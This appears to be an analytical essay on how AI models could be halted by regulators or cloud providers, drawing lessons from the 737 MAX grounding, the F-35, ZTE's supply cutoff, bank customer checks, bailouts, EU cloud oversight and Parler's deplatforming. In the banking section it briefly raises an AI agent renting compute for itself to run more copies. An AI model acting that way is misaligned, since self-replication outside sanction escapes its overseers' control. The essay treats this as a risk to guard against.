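Regulators, not Boeing, decided when the 737 MAX was safe enough to fly. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes reviews of seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes. Airline crews tested the redesigned controls in December 2019, and the FAA and Boeing flew certification tests in the summer of 2020. The public could comment on the design changes and the new pilot training. A board of experts who had played no part in the original approval examined Boeing's repairs. Aviation authorities from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the training.

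Even then, airlines had to install new software, separate some of the wiring and train their pilots before each aircraft could carry passengers again. The FAA also decided to inspect every newly built 737 MAX itself. By contrast, OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its training in October 2026.

Other countries made their own decisions about the 737 MAX. Brazil approved the aircraft in late 2020, and Canada and the EU in early 2021, but China still had its ban in place when Boeing published its annual report for 2020. The FAA could also keep a foreign airline's aircraft out of American airspace if the airline's home regulator did not require the new design or something equally safe. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* cites an international treaty, the Chicago Convention, as the basis for this. No comparable treaty lets a government turn away a foreign AI model, although some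 governments can do so under national law.

An aviation regulator also has advantages that would be hard to recreate for AI. Every airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and the regulator knows where each aircraft is. An airline can't copy an aircraft and fly the copy in secret. The danger was obvious after two crashes, whereas a model might help someone build a weapon long before anyone connected the model with the result.

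FAA certification did not keep a dangerous aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, out of service. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the United States, based on two of its pilots deceiving the FAA during the aircraft's evaluation. An AI developer could mislead a regulator in the same way if the regulator has to rely on the developer's own test results.

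AI models also lose their usefulness faster than aircraft. The 737 MAX was still useful after being grounded for 20 months, and Boeing could deliver most of those it had stored. AI developers overtake one another within months, so customers would probably have little use for a leading model after a 20-month halt. A review of that length would therefore amount to a permanent withdrawal, and the developer would oppose it far more strongly than a short review.

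### The F-35 and the protection of many suppliers

A very large supply chain may protect a product from cancellation, even though it did not save the 737 MAX from being grounded. The usual example is the F-35, a fighter jet made by Lockheed Martin. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022) calls it the Pentagon's largest procurement programme and notes that it was over its original budget and behind schedule. The Pentagon still planned to buy 2,456 of the jets, and eight partner countries shared the costs.

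Critics explain the programme's survival by "political engineering", the practice of spreading contracts over so many places that most lawmakers who opposed the programme would be voting against jobs in their own constituencies. Opalo's *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* quotes the journalist James Fallows, who explains that a $10 million contract in one congressional district wins the support of one representative, while two $5 million contracts in different districts win the support of two.

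Lockheed Martin has used this argument extensively. In 2013 it told politicians that the F-35 provided 125,000 jobs in 46 states, according to a report quoted by The Dish (2013). General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the programme for the Pentagon, called the approach "quite frankly a brilliant strategy". The company has an incentive to count generously, and its *Economic Impact* page now claims 1,650 suppliers and more than 290,000 jobs in 49 states.

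Spreading work this widely should be more useful in the Senate than in the House of Representatives. The map that Opalo reproduces showed F-35 parts coming from more than 90 congressional districts, about a fifth of the 435 House seats, but the 46 states with F-35 work elect 92 of the 100 senators. Some senators may still have little at stake, because the jobs are unevenly distributed. New Hampshire had the most jobs per resident in 2025, about one for every 314 people, according to Axios' *These states have the most F-35 fighter jet jobs* (2025). Utah, in second place, had little more than half that rate.

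These claims describe how the strategy is meant to work, and the F-35's survival doesn't prove that it worked. The armed forces also wanted the jet to replace ageing aircraft, and allies had already invested in it. Large programmes have many subcontractors partly because they are large, so we would expect important programmes to have both more subcontractors and a better chance of survival, even if the number of subcontractors had no effect on survival.

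Studies of congressional votes on bombers and missiles in the 1970s and 1980s, by James Lindsay and other political scientists, mostly found that lawmakers' ideology predicted their votes better than local jobs did. Lockheed Martin's F-22 fighter shows that a programme with many suppliers can still be cut. Its supporters pointed to jobs in 44 states, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58–40 against buying more, after the president had threatened a veto. Widespread contracts can probably decide a close vote, but they don't guarantee that a programme will survive if the government is determined to end it.

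A programme that is very hard to cancel can still be easy to pause. In October 2018, after a crash, the Pentagon grounded all its F-35s so that mechanics could inspect a fuel tube in the engines. Most were flying again within days. Suppliers had no reason to object, because the Pentagon kept buying the jets. The same may be true of AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's suppliers had little to lose from the training pauses of 2026 but would probably resist a permanent ban.

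The comparison with the F-35 is limited because the US government pays for the aircraft and can end the programme by no longer buying it, whereas AI developers get most of their money from private customers and investors. AI developers also have less to offer most lawmakers, because a finished data centre employs few people for its cost. Their political influence depends more on construction work, local tax revenue and the many Americans who own shares in their suppliers.

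### ZTE, a company cut off from its parts

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, shows how fast a supply cutoff can work when a company needs new parts every day. In 2017 it admitted to violating American sanctions by shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea. It paid $892 million, and the US Commerce Department suspended a further penalty, a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with American goods. The department imposed the ban on 15 April 2018. Officials said ZTE had made false statements about disciplining 35 employees involved in the shipments, according to Firstpost.

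ZTE could not make its products without American components. In early May, less than a month after the order, it announced that it had ceased its main operations, RCR Wireless reported. Having many suppliers did not protect ZTE, because one order bound all the American ones at once. This is a real example of the situation in the earlier calculation, where a government orders five interchangeable providers to stop.

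The ban ended after 89 days, on 13 July. Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm, reported that ZTE had by then paid another $1 billion and put $400 million into an American escrow account, which the US government could draw on for any later violation. ZTE also had to replace its whole board and senior management and accept compliance officers chosen by the government. The Commerce Department (2018) called these the harshest penalties and strictest compliance measures ever imposed in such a case.

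However, the ban ended partly for reasons unrelated to the department's grounds for imposing it. White House adviser Peter Navarro said that President Trump had agreed to lift it as a goodwill gesture to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), a note by the law firm Wiley, says that the ban had rattled ZTE's American suppliers and that members of both parties in Congress wanted to reinstate it. A government powerful enough to close a foreign company can also trade that power away in a negotiation about something else. If the US government halted a Chinese AI model on safety grounds, the Chinese government might reasonably expect the halt to be negotiable too.

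The suspended bans in the ZTE case could be useful in AI regulation. The first was suspended for a year before it took effect, and the new settlement included a second that the department could activate at once during a ten-year probation. A regulator could similarly let a developer keep selling a model under strict conditions, with a withdrawal order already prepared. The developer would know what it stood to lose, and the regulator wouldn't have to improvise as it did in June 2026.

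Before it lifted the ban, the department also allowed limited business with ZTE for a month from 2 July, including some of the work needed to maintain existing operations, according to Thompson Hine. Telephone companies in other countries relied on ZTE's equipment and had done nothing wrong. An order to withdraw an AI model could similarly let hospitals and utilities keep using it while they moved to another model, unless the model put them at risk.

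The main difference from ZTE's case is timing. ZTE needed a steady supply of components to make new phones, whereas an AI developer that could not buy more chips could keep running its models on the ones it already uses. Only a cutoff of rented compute would be as sudden. The order against ZTE also depended on American goods going to a foreign company, so a similar order would not obviously stop Amazon from renting chips in Virginia to a developer in California.

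### What banks know about their customers

Egan and Heim propose that compute providers be required to identify their customers, as banks have done for decades. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity could also stop an AI agent from renting computing power for itself, perhaps to run more copies, a problem that bankers never had to consider.

The results in banking should keep expectations modest. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money that flowed through the financial system. This is partly because banks have to find a few criminal payments among billions of ordinary ones. A compute provider that checks only its largest training customers should do better, but one looking for misuse of a finished model would face much the same problem as a bank.

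The duty has also led some banks to close the accounts of money-transfer companies and of charities that work in war zones, because checking these customers costs more than they bring in. A compute provider with a strict duty to check its customers might likewise refuse small or foreign developers that had done nothing wrong, but keep a customer like Anthropic, whose business would easily cover the cost of the checks. This would leave the largest developers with less competition.

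### Too important to fail

Bank supervisors can close a bank, but in a crisis they may not dare to. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, whose collapse would have spread losses to many other financial companies. In October Congress authorised $700 billion for further rescues. The government rescued AIG and other companies because they owed so much to others, even though several had behaved recklessly.

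In November 2025 a similar question arose about OpenAI, which had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure over eight years. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government guarantee could help finance AI chips. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a "backstop" for its commitments. Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he said was a different matter.

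David Sacks answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good argument about the product, since most of OpenAI's customers could move to another developer if it had enough chips. But it does not address the worry that led to the rescue of AIG, which was about losses to the company's creditors. A cloud company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI would not get its money back just because OpenAI's customers could switch to Google.

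A company in financial trouble is also a different problem from a company with a dangerous model. If a developer went bankrupt, a buyer could take over its weights and keep the model running, even if it were dangerous. A regulator can halt a model without ruining the company, as the government did in June. But if a halt lasts so long that the developer can no longer pay its suppliers, a government that fears the financial consequences may lift the halt too early.

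A government guarantee would make this worse. Suppose a government guarantees $100 billion of a developer's debts and would recover half of what it paid out if the developer went bankrupt. If halting the developer's main model raised the risk of bankruptcy from 5 to 25 percent, the halt would cost the government $10 billion on average. Like Amazon, the government would then have a financial reason to keep the model on sale.

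Banking also offers a more encouraging example. When an ordinary American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually closes it on a Friday and arranges for another bank to reopen its branches on Monday. Customers keep access to their insured deposits, and banks pay for the insurance. Because ordinary customers lose little, officials have much less reason to keep a failing bank open.

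Something similar might make AI models easier to stop. Developers could agree in advance which competitor would serve each important customer if a regulator halted a model, and contribute to a fund that covered part of the halted developer's fixed costs. At full capacity, Anthropic's four largest compute contracts will average about $6 billion a month, so a fund that paid half of that for three months would need $9 billion for Anthropic alone. The fund would have to exclude developers that had ignored known dangers, or it might encourage developers to take more risks, as the expectation of a bailout did with some banks.

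A bank's customers can be moved to another bank over a weekend because a dollar in one account is the same as a dollar in another. AI models are less interchangeable, so software that a company had carefully adapted to Claude might work badly with a different model. Another developer also might not have enough free chips to serve all the transferred customers on Monday morning.

### European oversight of cloud companies

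Banks also depend on a few cloud companies. The EU has responded by supervising some of them directly under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. That November, European financial authorities published their first list of technology suppliers they considered critical to the financial sector. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

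The authorities can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. If a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover for every day of refusal, for up to six months. The maximum total is less than two days' turnover, compared with about eleven days' turnover for a developer that ignores the Commission under the AI Act. National supervisors have a stronger power: as a last resort, they can require banks to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risk.

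The law shows that a government can supervise Amazon's cloud business as a supplier on which others depend. The AI Act does not provide for such supervision. But the law's purpose is to keep services running, so a supervisor who learned that a cloud company was about to cut off a large customer would probably see the cutoff as the danger. The law also requires banks to plan how they would leave a critical supplier. If hospitals and software companies had such plans for the AI models they use, a regulator could withdraw a model with less disruption.

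### How Parler lost its host and found another

Amazon Web Services' suspension of Parler, a small social network popular with American conservatives, is a clear example of a cloud company choosing to stop a customer's service without a government order. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores. On 9 January Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account the next day because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence, and it listed 98 examples. The site went offline on the night of 10 January.

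Parler sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice and wanted to favour Twitter, another customer. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the contract apparently let Amazon suspend a customer at once for breaking its rules, and she saw almost no evidence that Amazon had acted to help Twitter. If Amazon's contract with Anthropic contains a similar clause, Amazon might be able to suspend Anthropic just as quickly.

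Parler returned on 15 February, five weeks after it went offline. It had registered its web address with Epik, a company known for accepting customers that others refuse, and found a new host, SkySilk, a small cloud company near Los Angeles. In the meantime, a simple page with messages from its managers had appeared. The app returned to Apple's store in the spring, after Parler agreed to moderate more content, but it stayed out of Google's until September 2022.

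Parler's hosting company could stop the service within about a day, but only until Parler found a replacement. The app stores were harder to replace, so they had more influence on what Parler allowed. In AI, too, a cloud marketplace might gain more by setting conditions for selling a model than by refusing to run it.

Amazon also risked little. Parler was a small customer in which Amazon had no stake, and most of Amazon's other customers probably approved or did not care. A cloud company that acts quickly against such a customer may behave differently towards one like Anthropic, which is both a major customer and a large investment.

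A large AI developer would also find it harder to replace its provider than Parler did. Parler needed ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, whereas a large developer needs tens of thousands of scarce chips. If it depended on a single provider, it could be offline for much longer than Parler's five weeks. A smaller developer might avoid this if it could run its model on a few hundred chips from another provider.

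### The cases side by side

| Case | Suppliers | Who could order a stop | What happened | Where the likeness to AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | More than 600 smaller companies | Aviation regulators, each in its own country | American grounding lasted 20 months | Aircraft need certificates, keep their value and can't be copied |
| F-35 | 1,650, by the maker's count | Congress and the president could end purchases; the Pentagon could suspend flights | Programme survived; a safety stop in 2018 lasted only days for most jets | The government is the main customer |
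| ZTE | Many, with no substitute for the American ones | US Commerce Department | Main operations ceased within a month; ban lifted after 89 days | Developers can keep using chips they already have |
| Customer checks at banks | Thousands of banks | Each bank, under rules set by governments | Authorities seized less than 1 percent of criminal money | Few customers rent enough compute for a large training run |
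| Failing banks | Depositors and other lenders | Bank supervisors | Officials close ordinary banks over a weekend; governments rescued some of the largest firms in 2008 | Models are harder to exchange than deposits |
| EU oversight of cloud companies | 19 on the first list | National supervisors, by restricting banks' use of a service | Authorities can inspect, recommend changes and impose small fines | The aim is to keep services running |
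| Parler | One main host and two app stores | Amazon, Apple and Google, each for its own service | Site offline for five weeks | Ordinary servers are easy to replace, and Amazon had little at stake |
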